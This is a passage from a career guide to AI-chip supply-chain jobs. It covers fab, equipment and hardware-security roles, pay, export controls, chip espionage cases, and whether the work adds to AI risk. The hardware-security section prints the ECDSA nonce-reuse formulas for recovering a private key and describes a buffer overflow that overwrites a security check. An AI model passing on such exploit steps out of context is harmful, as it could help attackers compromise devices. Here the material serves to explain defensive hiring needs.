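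| Process integration or yield engineer | Process steps, experiments, statistics | Bachelor's to PhD in electrical engineering, materials or physics | 1–3 years | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Growth of compute |
| Packaging engineer | Heat, materials, mechanical stress | Bachelor's or master's in engineering | About 3 years | TSMC, SK Hynix, Amkor | Growth of compute |
| Test engineer | Electronics, programming, statistics | Bachelor's in electrical engineering | About 3 years | Foundries, chip designers | Growth of compute; records for verification |
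| Field service engineer | Mechatronics, optics, vacuum | Technical or bachelor's degree | 2–3 years | ASML, Tokyo Electron | Growth of compute; who gets chips |
| Equipment designer | Optics, mechanics, control | Master's or PhD in physics or engineering | About 5 years | ASML, Applied Materials, KLA | Growth of compute |
| Hardware security architect | Chip architecture, roots of trust, cryptography | Bachelor's to PhD in electrical engineering or computing | 7–8 years | Nvidia, OpenAI | Verification; protection from theft |
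| Firmware security engineer | C, secure boot, attestation | Bachelor's in computing | About 4 years | Chip and server companies | Verification; protection from theft |
| Hardware security tester | Reverse engineering, laboratory electronics | Often computer engineering | 7 years, or an exceptional record | OpenAI, security laboratories | Verification; protection from theft |
| Formal verification engineer | Logic, circuit design | Master's or PhD | About 4 years | Chip designers, design-software firms | Protection from sabotage |
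| Fleet-telemetry developer | Server software, certificates, attestation | Bachelor's in computing | About 3 years | Nvidia, cloud companies | Who gets chips |
| Export-compliance engineer | Chip performance, export rules | Engineering, sometimes law | About 3 years | Chip companies, BIS | Who gets chips |

### Process and statistics for fabs

TSMC (2026) wants applicants for a process integration job in Arizona to have a degree in electrical engineering, materials science or physics, and experience of improving the whole process, from the transistors to the wiring above them. TSMC's 2025 advertisement *Sr Process Integration Engineer* set the minimum at a bachelor's degree and three years' engineering work, or a master's and one year. TSMC also recruits students who will graduate in 2027. New engineers usually specialise first, and TSMC's *Module Process Engineer* lists nine areas to choose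 from, including etching, lithography and metrology.

Engineers in these areas use much the same statistics, though the physics differs. TSMC's *Senior Process Engineer*, for example, is a lithography job that involves designing experiments and "statistical process control". For the latter, an engineer plots a measurement such as film thickness over time and sets limits three standard deviations either side of its usual value. About 0.27% of points fall outside those limits by chance alone, so a fab that adds one point a day to each of 1,000 charts gets nearly three false alarms a day. The engineer has to decide which alarms justify stopping a machine.

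Experiments require similar judgement. Suppose an engineer tries a new etching time on 12 wafers from a batch of 25, and their average yield is two percentage points higher than that of the other 13. If yield normally varies between wafers with a standard deviation of four points, the standard error of the difference is 4 × √(1/12 + 1/13), or 1.6 points, so the gain could easily be luck. The engineer would need about 63 wafers in each group, or about five batches in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real two-point gain at the usual 5% significance level.

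The effect of one setting can also depend on another. Raising the temperature might add two points of yield and raising the pressure might add one, but raising both might lose three. An engineer who changed one setting at a time would miss this. An engineer can find it by testing every combination, which takes eight runs for three settings with two values each.

The job suits people who like using incomplete data to work out why a number changed. They also have to accept working outside normal hours, because a fab never closes. TSMC's Arizona engineers work scheduled night shifts and are on call on weekends.

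### Mechanics, optics and control for machines

ASML hires people with little experience for some technical jobs. Its *Field service engineer* advertised EUV jobs in Ireland, starting in summer 2026, for graduates with no more than two years' relevant work, and offered training. Its *Field Service Engineer* lists DUV jobs in Arizona, the lowest grade of which is open to people with a bachelor's degree, or a technical or two-year associate degree plus two years' technical work. Higher grades require two or three years' experience with ASML's DUV machines or elsewhere in the chip industry. Cymer Korea, ASML's laser business there, hires new electrical engineers who speak Korean and English and prefers those who know something about lasers, vacuum or optics.

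Engineers in these jobs need a feel for very small errors. Silicon expands by about 2.6 parts per million per degree Celsius, so a 300 mm wafer that warms by a hundredth of a degree grows by about 8 nanometres. The scanner can correct for uniform expansion, but only if its sensors measure the expansion properly.

Control engineering is the mathematics of making such corrections. A sensor measures how far the stage carrying the wafer is from its target, and a controller pushes the stage back. If each push removes half the remaining error, an error of 100 nanometres falls below 1 nanometre after seven pushes. If each push moves the stage by 2.2 times the error, the stage overshoots and each error is 20% larger than the last, so the stage starts to shake. Real controllers are more complicated, but their designers also have to balance correcting too slowly against correcting too hard.

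An EUV mirror reflects about 70% of the light that reaches it, so ten mirrors in a row pass on about 2.8%. If contamination lowers each mirror's reflectivity by just one percentage point, to 69%, the wafer gets 13% less light. Air absorbs EUV light too, so service engineers also need to know how to maintain a vacuum and find leaks.

Designers use this knowledge to invent new parts, while service engineers use it to find which part has failed, usually under time pressure and by following a strict procedure. In Arizona, service engineers work 12-hour shifts, swap between days and nights every eight weeks, and spend more than half their time in the clean room. ASML also requires applicants to be legally allowed to access controlled technology, which rules out some people because of their nationality.

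### Circuits, firmware and cryptography for chip security

Nvidia advertised for a Senior Security Architect in 2025 and asked for at least eight years of relevant work or research, so a doctorate might count towards the total. Candidates had to understand large-chip design and be able to write C or C++, assembly, a scripting language and the hardware description language Verilog. OpenAI, which is developing its own AI chips, wants an engineer to take charge of their security from the first boot to the data centre. A copy of the advertisement lists a minimum of seven years' experience.

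Verilog looks like a programming language but describes circuits that all work at once. On a chip running at two billion cycles a second, a signal has half a nanosecond to reach the next circuit. If it arrives late, that circuit may act on an old value, such as "signature valid" from a previous check.

Firmware engineers usually work with little memory and few built-in protections against mistakes. If a program sets aside 256 bytes for a message but doesn't check the length the sender gives, a 300-byte message overwrites the next 44 bytes of memory, which might hold the result of a security check. OpenAI's *Offensive Security Engineer, Hardware* job involves finding such flaws. The company wants experience in reverse-engineering firmware, building secure boot and using laboratory tools such as oscilloscopes.

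Few of these engineers need to invent new cryptography, but they need enough mathematics to see how a sound method can fail. In ECDSA, a common kind of digital signature, the chip calculates:

s = (h + r × d) ÷ k

Here h is the hash of the message and d is the private key. The chip must choose a new secret number, k, each time, and it publishes r, which it works out from k. (All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number.) If the chip uses the same k for two messages, anyone can recover first k and then the private key:

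k = (h₁ − h₂) ÷ (s₁ − s₂)

d = (s₁ × k − h₁) ÷ r

Hackers found a signing key for Sony's PlayStation 3 this way in 2010.

People interested in firmware security can test their skills at little cost. Nvidia asks its firmware engineers to follow published standards such as DICE, which a chip uses to derive its identity partly from the code it starts, and SPDM, which the parts of a server use to check one another. Anyone can read these standards and simulate OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust, on an ordinary computer. Software engineers may find it easier to start with data-centre systems. For example, OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Host Assurance* runs the services that give each machine an identity and check how it started.

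### Jobs outside the chip companies

Research institutes turn technical knowledge into proposals that governments and companies can use. 80,000 Hours' *AI security*, a 2026 career guide, recommends RAND, IAPS and CNAS, among others. A small institute can have a large effect. Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving writes in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* that IAPS was the first to promote location verification publicly. The Trump administration later mentioned the idea in its AI Action Plan, and Nvidia developed it as a feature. Coefficient Giving is a charitable funder that supports this field, so it has an interest in the field's successes.

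In 2023, 80,000 Hours was unsure whether governments were ready to hire AI hardware experts directly. In 2026, it counted the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute among the best-established employers in AI security. BIS also needs engineers who can judge export licence applications.

Standards bodies rarely offer a first job. Most engineers who write specifications such as SPDM work for a member company, and the writing is usually an extra duty for somebody with experience. The work may be valuable, because Chaver thinks few technical standards for AI security are ready to go into legislation and lists standards writers among the people the field most needs. Newcomers can still do some of the preparation. For example, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) compares existing security standards and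 was supervised by a mentor from IAPS through SPAR, a research training programme.

Start-ups are building the verification devices themselves, and the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board has listed jobs at two of these companies. Lucid Computing wanted a hardware engineer to work on attestation and someone to lead security at a site where testers attack verification devices on a working GPU cluster. The security lead would have to assume that the people running the building might be among the attackers. Amodo, in Sheffield and London, wanted a specialist to lead the development of verification hardware.

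Much of this work depends on grants. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offers $2 million to $10 million in total for designs and prototypes. If each engineer costs $300,000 a year, including equipment and overheads, that would pay for about 7 to 33 engineer-years, enough for a few small teams.

Universities employ some of the cryptographers. In Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols for proving properties of AI*, a researcher sought funding to work at the Sorbonne on proving facts about a training run, such as how many operations it used, without revealing anything else about it. The researcher thought the most likely way to fail was to find only methods that were too expensive or too easy to attack.

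Commercial analysts do related work with fewer technical requirements. SemiAnalysis had 44 open jobs, half of them in research. For one junior post, it asked for clear writing, comfort with spreadsheets and up to three years' experience, but no computing degree. The analyst has to distinguish the GPUs a cloud company has announced from those it has installed, a useful skill for forecasting compute or tracing chips. Investors are among the firm's main customers, though, so much of the research serves them.

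### Pay and shortages

The clearest pay figures are for chip security jobs in the United States. They come from two Nvidia job advertisements, *Senior Hardware Security Architect, Cryptographic Keys* (2025) and *Senior Security Architect* (2026), and two OpenAI advertisements, one for a *Hardware Security Engineer, Trusted Computing and Cryptography* (now closed) and one for work on the security of OpenAI's own chips.

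| Job | Annual pay, before any shares |
|---|---|
| Nvidia, cryptographic keys | $148,000–287,500 |
| Nvidia, root of trust | $184,000–356,500 |
| OpenAI, security of its own chips | $266,000–445,000 |
| OpenAI, trusted computing and cryptography | $308,000–465,000 |

The employers set these ranges, and California requires most companies to publish them. They are good evidence of what a new employee might earn, but each range probably covers several levels of seniority. They are a poor guide to pay in other countries. For its Irish service jobs, ASML promises a "competitive salary" and allowances for meals and commuting, but gives no figure. 80,000 Hours thinks non-profits and small companies can match what other security employers pay, while governments pay less.

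Claims of a shortage mostly come from organisations that want more people to apply. 80,000 Hours says the field needs people "across the board", and Chaver reports the greatest need for mid-career security engineers and people who have built AI infrastructure. The pay at OpenAI suggests that such people are scarce. It is much weaker evidence about the prospects of new graduates, and 80,000 Hours notes that the field has far more junior people than senior ones.

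In fabrication and equipment, demand varies by company. TSMC expects volume production at its second Arizona fab in the second half of 2027 and has announced more fabs and two packaging plants, according to TSMC's *PID*. ASML has record orders, but Simplify Jobs' profile of the company also mentions 1,700 layoffs and protests that began in April 2026. The profile is weak evidence and doesn't break the layoffs down by job, so they may not have affected service engineers.

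### How many specialists are there?

80,000 Hours published its guide to AI hardware careers when the field was very small. In mid-2023 its author, Erich Grunewald, counted about 10 to 20 full-time equivalents working on compute governance out of concern about existential risk, in addition to 3 to 12 forecasters. He asked around and added up the people he knew of while working for IAPS, which employs such specialists.

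80,000 Hours was keenest on people who already had hardware expertise. It advised graduates to get experience at Nvidia or a similar company, and was unsure whether beginners should choose this field. It also warned that a high industry salary can be hard to give up, and suggested saving more than usual or donating everything above a set amount.

Chaver's newer estimate covers people working on the security of AI infrastructure, which overlaps with compute governance. About 120 people had contributed significantly, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 full-time workers. Of the 120, 20 to 30 worked on verifying what data centres do, and 2 to 10 on preventing misuse, for instance with FlexHEG devices. If those 22 to 40 people gave the same share of their time as the others, they were equivalent to about 7 to 20 full-time workers. That is no clear increase on the 2023 count, although the two counts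 cover different work. Chaver calls the investigation shallow, and it probably missed some private and independent projects.

Interest may be growing faster than the number of jobs. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop on verifying AI development in May 2026, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*, though many probably worked on software or evaluations rather than chips.

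### Is there time?

The next table shows when someone starting a four-year degree in 2027 would have the experience employers asked for in their advertisements. It assumes three years of work for the TSMC job and seven to eight for chip security.

| Starting point in 2027 | Senior process engineer at TSMC | Senior chip-security engineer |
|---|---|---|
| New graduate | 2030 | 2034–2035 |
| Beginner starting a degree | 2034 | 2038–2039 |

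Rules on chips could arrive much sooner. For example, the Chip Security Act could require its first mechanisms by December 2027. Features inside the chips would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate that a project started in January 2027 would finish between mid-2028 and early 2031. A 2027 graduate could do junior work on such a project. Someone starting a degree that year would probably miss most of the design work, but could help test the chips, inspect them and fix their flaws.

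Forecasts of when AI will match experts at most work differ by decades, so nobody can plan around a date. 80,000 Hours is revising its advice because of fast AI progress, and its *Our top tips for becoming a better applicant* suggests that the hours left in a career now matter more than ever. Suppose a student thinks there is a 50% chance that the most important decisions about AI will come before 2031. Judged only by its effect on AI risk, a four-year degree would then have to make the student's later work at least twice as useful to be worth the wait. A gain that large is plausible for chip security, where an untrained person can do little, but less so for policy research or data analysis.

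AI tools could shorten training and design work. OpenAI has engineers who help leading semiconductor companies use its AI in design, verification and physical design, according to OpenAI's *Design Verification, Forward Deployed Engineering*. OpenAI says it wants to "materially reduce design cycles", but it sells the tools and gives no figure for the time saved. Companies want the help because chips are growing more complex much faster than the time, computing power and expertise available to check them, according to a paper from Nvidia on the industry site SemiWiki. The paper also warns that AI will help only if engineers are realistic about it, because a design can score well on standard measures of testing and still be wrong. Neither source shows how much design work AI now does.

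Even if AI made chip design much faster, other delays would remain. Suppose a new chip takes 30 months, with 18 for design and verification and 12 for fabrication, packaging and laboratory tests. If AI halved the time for design and verification, the project would take 21 months. One serious mistake in the finished silicon could add back much of the nine months saved, since the fab would have to make new masks and wafers.

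For people entering the field, skill at checking designs will probably stay useful longer than skill at writing them, because AI tools that write circuits quickly give verification engineers more to check. AI may take over some of the checking too. Jobs that involve handling machines and chips, such as field service and physical-security testing, are harder to automate for now.

### Experienced engineers, graduates and beginners

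An engineer with several years in hardware security can apply now. 80,000 Hours thinks they can learn the necessary AI concepts on the job, and suggests a week-long course or a fellowship for anyone who wants to explore first. Coefficient Giving offers grants to people changing careers. The main choice is between a frontier AI company, which has urgent problems to solve and pays well, and a start-up or institute that works on verification for everyone. Some engineers may be more useful in their current jobs, if they can persuade a chipmaker to adopt a better design or write a standard that its competitors will follow.

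An experienced process or equipment engineer has fewer options, because no inspectorate for chip production exists yet. The obvious moves are to supply-chain research, export compliance or BIS. An engineer can also keep a fab job and advise researchers for a few hours a month to find out whether they enjoy policy questions.

A recent graduate has to choose between learning on real chips and working on AI risk straight away. In two or three years at a chip company, a graduate can learn things that are hard to learn at an institute, such as how an engineer would cheat an inspection. For those interested in security, a junior firmware or verification job is probably better preparation than a job in a fab. Graduates who expect dangerous AI within a few years may prefer to learn one narrow subject quickly, as 80,000 Hours now suggests, through a fellowship such as MATS or SPAR. They can still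 move into industry if their forecast is wrong.

Beginners should first test their interest, for example by writing a small circuit in Verilog or analysing a public set of factory data. Degrees in computer or electrical engineering keep the most options open, since graduates can go into chips, software or power systems if priorities change. Someone who wants to start work sooner could take a two-year technical degree and then do two years of technical work, which would meet ASML's minimum for a service job in Arizona by about 2031. In the same four years, a career changer with good spreadsheet skills could become an experienced supply-chain analyst without another degree.

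## How does competition between states limit and expose the people in these jobs?

Export laws, trade-secret laws and spies all affect engineers in this industry, in ways that depend partly on citizenship. An American may need a government licence to repair a machine for SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker. A Chinese citizen at an American toolmaker can usually help design an etching machine, but her employer probably couldn't get permission to teach her the newest transistor process. Courts in Taiwan and South Korea have sent engineers to prison for taking chip secrets to foreign companies.

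### Americans who work for Chinese chipmakers

Most export controls apply to products and technical information, so they may not cover a foreign machine with no American content. In October 2022, BIS closed part of this gap by requiring "U.S. persons" to get a licence for some activities that support advanced chipmaking in China (BIS, 2022). The term covers American citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, wherever they are, as well as anyone in the United States.

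A U.S. person needs a licence to authorise or carry out deliveries to a Chinese-owned fab that makes advanced chips, or to service equipment there. Advanced chips include logic chips made on a 16/14-nanometre or finer process and the denser kinds of memory. For deliveries of chipmaking equipment and materials, the requirement can apply even if the person doesn't know whether the fab makes advanced chips. The U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally refuses these licence applications.

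Whether an American needs a licence to repair chipmaking equipment in China can depend on who employs her. eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, in the version in force in August 2026, exempts individuals who work for companies based in the United States or most allied countries, unless a Chinese company owns a majority of the employer. An American employed by ASML could therefore repair a Dutch scanner at SMIC without breaking this rule, although other rules might stop her. If SMIC employed her to do the same repair, she would need a licence. The rule also exempts clerical work, so SMIC could still hire her to run its payroll.

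The rule also leaves out packaging and testing that don't change a chip's technology level. This gap is sizeable because packaging can limit the supply of AI chips, though other export rules may fill some of it. A separate part of the regulation bars U.S. persons, whoever employs them, from any work they know may help Chinese military intelligence.

ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls* predicted in 2022 that the rule would make engineering work for Chinese chip companies "very difficult, if not impossible" for U.S. persons. That still looks right for engineers at advanced Chinese fabs, because the later exemption doesn't cover anyone employed by a Chinese company.

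A deliberate violation of U.S. export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Three people charged in March 2026 in connection with $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers also face up to 20 years, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*. Companies usually pay the largest penalties. Applied Materials, for example, agreed in February 2026 to pay $252 million for exporting chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List. An engineer who is unsure whether the rules allow work at a particular fab can ask BIS for an advisory opinion before accepting work there.

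### When showing a colleague a file counts as an export

A company makes a deemed export when it shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. According to BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024), the export is treated as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An Indian who becomes British therefore counts as British, even if she keeps her Indian citizenship, according to BIS's answers to exporters. The rule does not apply to US permanent residents or naturalised citizens, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*.

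The October 2022 controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment exempt deemed exports. A company can therefore show a Chinese employee in California many designs that it could not email to the same person in Shanghai.

This exemption was controversial inside the Commerce Department. Officials had decided that access to foreign talent was worth the risk that some Chinese employees would unlawfully pass on what they learned, according to the department's Office of Inspector General in *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024). They also expected companies to protect their own secrets. Most public comments supported the exemption and warned that a licence requirement would hurt recruitment and force companies to remove experienced staff.

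The inspector general objected that BIS had no programme to test whether companies' safeguards worked, but did not challenge the exemption. BIS agreed to do more and planned extra outreach to companies. The objection seems fair, because a company has less reason to guard old secrets than those that earn it money, even when the old ones would still help a rival state.

In September 2024 BIS added licence requirements for a few newer technologies, and these do apply to Chinese employees in the United States.

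### A job offer for a Chinese graduate

If an American toolmaker hires a Chinese citizen who has finished a doctorate in electrical engineering at an American university, export rules regulate what the company can show her but don't regulate the hiring itself, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. The table below follows the June 2026 text of eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*.

| Task | Does the company need a licence to show her the technology? |
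|---|---|
| Designing an advanced dry-etching machine | No |
| Working with controlled high-bandwidth memory technology | No |
| Developing a process for gate-all-around transistors | Yes |
| Developing masks for EUV lithography | Yes |
| Designing certain scanning electron microscopes | Yes |
| Writing software that extracts a chip's layout | Yes, for the source code |

TSMC's 2-nanometre process uses gate-all-around transistors, in which the part that switches the current on and off surrounds the channel that carries it. The table covers only the main recent controls, and older ones can still apply to a particular machine. The toolmaker's export-compliance engineer would have to classify the technology in each project before she joined it.

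BIS normally refuses licences for Chinese citizens to see the technologies marked "yes", but the application would still take time. BIS has nine days for a first review, and other departments then have 30 days to comment, according to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. Committees settle any disagreement. BIS is supposed to finish within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the applicant's answers to questions. Reviews took an average of 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, according to the US-China Business Council (2026), which represents companies that want faster approvals. Both averages cover all kinds of exports, so they are only a rough guide to her case.

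The toolmaker would probably offer her a job on the etching team and block her access to files on gate-all-around processes. She could do useful work there, but the company's customers increasingly need machines for gate-all-around transistors, so she might miss important meetings and find it harder to get promoted. If the job mainly involved those transistors, the company could apply for a licence and expect a refusal, or hire somebody else. A Chinese colleague who joined by 6 September 2024 could generally keep access to the mask and microscope technology, although gate-all-around technology has separate conditions.

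Permanent residency in the United States would remove these limits and open the American job to her. It would also make her a U.S. person wherever she went. She would then need a licence to service machines for an advanced Chinese fab, which would close off a similar job at SMIC.

The rules in the last two rows of the table also affect work on checking chips for tampering, which relies on electron microscopes and layout software. A Chinese citizen could help develop such tools in published university research, but would probably have trouble doing so at an American company.

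### Security clearances

Most jobs at commercial fabs, toolmakers and chip designers don't require a security clearance, which gives access to classified information, but some jobs in government and defence electronics do. Applicants for an American clearance normally have to be US citizens sponsored by an employer. Investigators ask about debts, past conduct and foreign ties, so an engineer whose parents live in Shanghai may face more questions.

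Someone with a security clearance must report foreign travel and close, continuing contact with foreigners. If they don't, they can lose the clearance, and therefore the job. They may also need approval to publish. Unlawfully disclosing national defence information is punishable by up to ten years in prison for each offence.

### Rules in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands

These three countries rely less on a worker's citizenship. Their main laws punish anyone who takes protected technology to the wrong place.

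| | Whom it binds | What it forbids | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Anyone who obtains secrets about a "national core key technology" | Taking or leaking them for use abroad, or for a foreign power or China | 3–10 years in prison for use abroad; 5–12 if for a foreign power or China |
| South Korea | Anyone with access to a "national core technology" | Taking or leaking it for use abroad | At least 3 years in prison, and since July 2025 a fine of up to 6.5 billion won |
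| Netherlands | Anyone who exports controlled technology, including by email | Sending it outside the EU without a required licence | Up to 6 years in prison for a deliberate offence |

Taiwan's list includes chipmaking processes more advanced than 14 nanometres, according to ABC Color's *Taiwán impone penas de hasta 10 años de cárcel* (2026), so it covers the processes used for leading AI chips. Taiwan also requires people who work on listed technologies with substantial government funding to get permission to visit China, both during the work and for up to three years after they leave it. Violators can be fined NT$2 million to NT$10 million (about $60,000–$310,000). The travel rule would not cover most TSMC engineers, because their work is privately funded.

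South Korean companies in strategic industries can designate key specialists, agree with them on limits to later work for foreign competitors, and ask the government for their travel records. Courts also enforce ordinary non-compete agreements. In July 2026, *South Korean court bars former Samsung NAND designers* (Wang, 2026) reported that a court had barred two former Samsung flash memory designers from working for SK Hynix until 30 April 2027. This keeps them out of one of the few companies that could use all their skills for more than nine months.

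The Netherlands has no deemed-export rule, so under Dutch law ASML can show a controlled design to a Chinese engineer at its headquarters, though it needs a licence to email some designs to Shanghai. Contracts provide much of the remaining protection, but ASML's confidentiality clauses are difficult to enforce in China, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*. A former employee who stays in Europe is easier to prosecute. In July 2025, a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian who had worked at ASML and NXP to three years in prison for passing chip information to Russia in breach of sanctions.

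### TSMC and Tokyo Electron

The best-known recent spying case in Taiwan involved Chen Li-ming, who had worked in yield engineering at TSMC before joining the marketing division of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. Prosecutors quoted in Taipei Times' *Offenders sentenced up to 10 years for spying on TSMC* (2026) said he repeatedly asked two engineers still at TSMC for confidential information between late 2023 and the first half of 2025. The engineers photographed material about etching equipment for the 2-nanometre process. Tokyo Electron, a supplier that wanted to sell more machines, could use this material to evaluate and improve its own equipment.

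TSMC noticed irregularities and reported them on 8 July 2025. By the end of August, prosecutors had charged all three with offences including stealing trade secrets and taking core technology for use abroad. Prosecutors sought 14 years for Chen and nine and seven for the engineers. In April 2026 the court sentenced them to ten, three and two years respectively. A fourth TSMC employee, Chen Wei-chieh, received six years, and a Tokyo Electron employee received a suspended ten-month sentence. On 30 July the Supreme Court rejected the appeals of the two men with the longest sentences, making them final, according to CNA's *台積電洩密案 前工程師陳力銘判10年、陳韋傑6年定讞* (2026).

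Prosecutors also charged the subsidiary with failing to supervise Chen Li-ming, the first time they had used the National Security Act against a company. The court fined the subsidiary NT$150 million (about $5 million), more than the NT$120 million prosecutors had requested. The subsidiary could avoid the fine by paying TSMC NT$100 million and the treasury NT$50 million. After the first charges, Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that the information reached anyone else.

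Engineers at fabs and toolmakers have to share data as part of their ordinary work to make their machines run, so a former colleague's request for a few photographs may look like routine help. An engineer should find out whether an agreement between the companies covers the data, and ask for written permission if that is unclear.

### Samsung's memory recipe

The South Korean cases concern a process for making 18-nanometre DRAM. In September 2016 a Samsung engineer surnamed Park allegedly copied the specifications by hand onto 12 pages and took them out of the company. Park is now the subject of an Interpol notice. Investigators found that former Samsung employees had used the material at the Chinese memory maker CXMT, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung employee's chip leak sentence cut on appeal*.

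One of them, surnamed Jeon, oversaw equipment investment at CXMT and received about 2.9 billion won over six years, or roughly $330,000 a year. In April 2026 a court sentenced Jeon to seven years for leaking national core technology. An appeal court reduced the sentence to five years in October, partly because Jeon had not worked directly on chip development and had testified in a related case.

Kim, who led the first phase of CXMT's development, was sentenced to seven years in prison in February 2025, reduced to six on appeal. The Supreme Court ordered a retrial, and in April 2026 he was sentenced to six years and four months and fined 200 million won. Prosecutors had sought 20 years. The Straits Times' *Ex-Samsung engineer handed 6-year jail sentence in South Korea over China leak* reported that the Supreme Court had significantly widened criminal liability for industrial espionage that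 February. Other former Samsung employees are still on trial.

South Korean authorities said the leak had helped prepare the way for China to develop high-bandwidth memory, according to Reuters' *Former Samsung researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026). That is plausible, because high-bandwidth memory is made by stacking DRAM chips, and a company needs good DRAM first. But CXMT would still have to learn to thin, connect and bond the chips, which an old DRAM recipe would not cover.

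### When one country's law conflicts with another's

The MATCH Act could subject ASML's Chinese service engineers to conflicting US and Chinese rules. Suppose a scanner breaks at SMIC, and BIS refuses a licence to repair it. ASML tells its local engineer to stay away, but SMIC's contract promises the repair. According to IO+, China could severely punish a foreign company for breaking such a contract because of another country's sanctions, under decrees it issued in 2026. ASML would have to risk punishment in one country or the other.

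The engineer could be at risk too. IO+ describes the decrees only as a threat to companies, but China's 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law also forbids individuals to carry out or help carry out foreign restrictions that discriminate against Chinese companies. It is uncertain how officials would treat a service engineer who followed a manager's instruction. A foreign manager may be able to leave China, while a Chinese engineer will probably have to keep living and working there.

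ASML could reduce the risk to local staff by having lawyers and senior managers at headquarters make the decision in writing. SMIC could also offer to hire the engineer directly. A Chinese citizen who accepted would not normally count as a U.S. person, but could still break ASML's confidentiality agreement by using ASML's manuals or software.

When BIS reviews a U.S. person's application for a licence to work with an advanced Chinese fab, it considers "contract sanctity", meaning whether a refusal would break an existing contract. Having such a contract does not entitle the applicant to a licence.

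### Recruiters and intelligence services

Foreign companies often have legitimate reasons to recruit experienced engineers, so an unusually good offer is only a warning sign. The risk is clearer when a recruiter asks for documents, wants to meet secretly or offers the engineer a false name, as happened to former ASML engineers in China's EUV project. Huawei has tried to recruit ASML engineers on a large scale since at least 2020, focusing on Chinese employees, according to heise online.

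An engineer can break the law by sharing an employer's secrets while applying for a new job. A former SK Hynix employee leaked secrets about image sensors to Chinese companies while looking for work, including at Huawei's chip-design unit. Wang (2026) reported in *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets* that the Seoul High Court had upheld an 18-month sentence. Candidates can describe their skills and published work without bringing an employer's slides to an interview.

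Employees may also come under pressure after they move. Jeon told the appeal court that CXMT's former chief executive, David Wang, had demanded Samsung's recipes from Korean employees in late 2016 and threatened to report them to the South Korean government if they refused. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo obtained Jeon's written statement. The statement is one person's account, and Jeon had a strong reason to seek leniency. If it is accurate, CXMT used the employees' fear of prosecution to get more secrets from them.

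The 2026 Nvidia inquiry raises the separate question of what employees should disclose. American officials have accused a former Megaspeed executive of ties to Chinese intelligence, which China denies and nobody has publicly proved. Jensen Huang testified that he had not volunteered his connection with her to Nvidia's board and did not believe he had given her sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*. IANS reported that the board's independent investigation into reports that foreign intelligence had targeted Huang was still under way in early December.

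A company can require disclosure without evidence of spying. Megaspeed was a customer. According to a congressman's account of the general counsel's testimony in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), the executive had also asked Huang for a job at Nvidia. Either fact would be a good reason to tell a compliance officer about a personal connection. Employees without a security clearance usually have to report such contacts only if their company's rules say so, so those rules need to cover senior executives as well as engineers.

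### Effects on a career

A government can close a market before the engineers who serve it have time to retrain. BIS says the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, most of them for SMIC and Huawei. Between April and December 2025, BIS granted 16 new ones. The periods differ in length, and BIS was promoting its new strictness, but the drop is large enough to matter to sales and service engineers who specialised in those customers. IO+ estimates that the MATCH Act would put up to $9 billion of ASML's Chinese sales at risk. Engineers who can move to another country's fabs will be safer than those whose language, family or visa ties them to one place.

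Engineers at foreign-owned fabs in China also face a career risk. BIS now requires licences for equipment sent to Korean- and Taiwanese-owned plants there and controls the plants' capacity and technology level. An engineer who spends five years at such a plant may fall behind colleagues who work on newer processes at home.

**Publishing.** Fundamental research that scientists ordinarily publish is exempt from American export licensing, according to BIS's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*. A university team can therefore publish a new way to detect tampering and discuss it with Chinese colleagues. The exemption may not apply if a sponsor can forbid publication, or if the team needs a chipmaker's confidential design files. Company engineers usually need their employer's permission to publish anything from their work, so they have a harder time showing the next employer what they can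 do.

The same secrecy would complicate an international agreement on AI chips. Inspectors would need to see yields, designs or production records that engineers could now go to prison for disclosing. Governments would have to write exceptions into these laws before asking process engineers to answer inspectors' questions.

Chinese engineers have reason to worry that employers will see them as risks. The inspector general's report did not oppose the exemption that lets Chinese nationals see controlled technology, but it warned that some might release it to China without permission. Huawei has recruited Chinese staff at ASML, which may also make managers warier of those who stayed. In 2022, the US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage, after acknowledging a harmful perception that it treated people with ties to China differently. It is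 unclear how many chip engineers have lost jobs or offers because of such suspicion, as there seems to be no public count.

Nationality is a poor guide to who will leak secrets. Suppose a company employs 2,000 Chinese engineers and two of them pass on secrets. A manager who distrusted the whole group would be wrong about 1,998 people. The manager would also miss leaks like those in Taiwan and South Korea, which came from people at the centre of their own country's chip industry. Companies can instead limit each file to the people who need it and look for unusual access, regardless of nationality. TSMC found its leak through an internal investigation of irregularities.

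## Does taking such a job reduce AI risk or add to it?

An engineer who breaks no law and leaks no secrets may still add to AI risk, because most jobs in this supply chain make AI chips cheaper or more plentiful. If developers already have too little time to make their systems safe, more chips could leave them with even less. One engineer's effect is usually very small. Security work is easier to justify than production work. It is harder to say whether keeping chips from China reduces the risk, because that depends partly on what American developers would do with a longer lead.

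### More chips, faster AI

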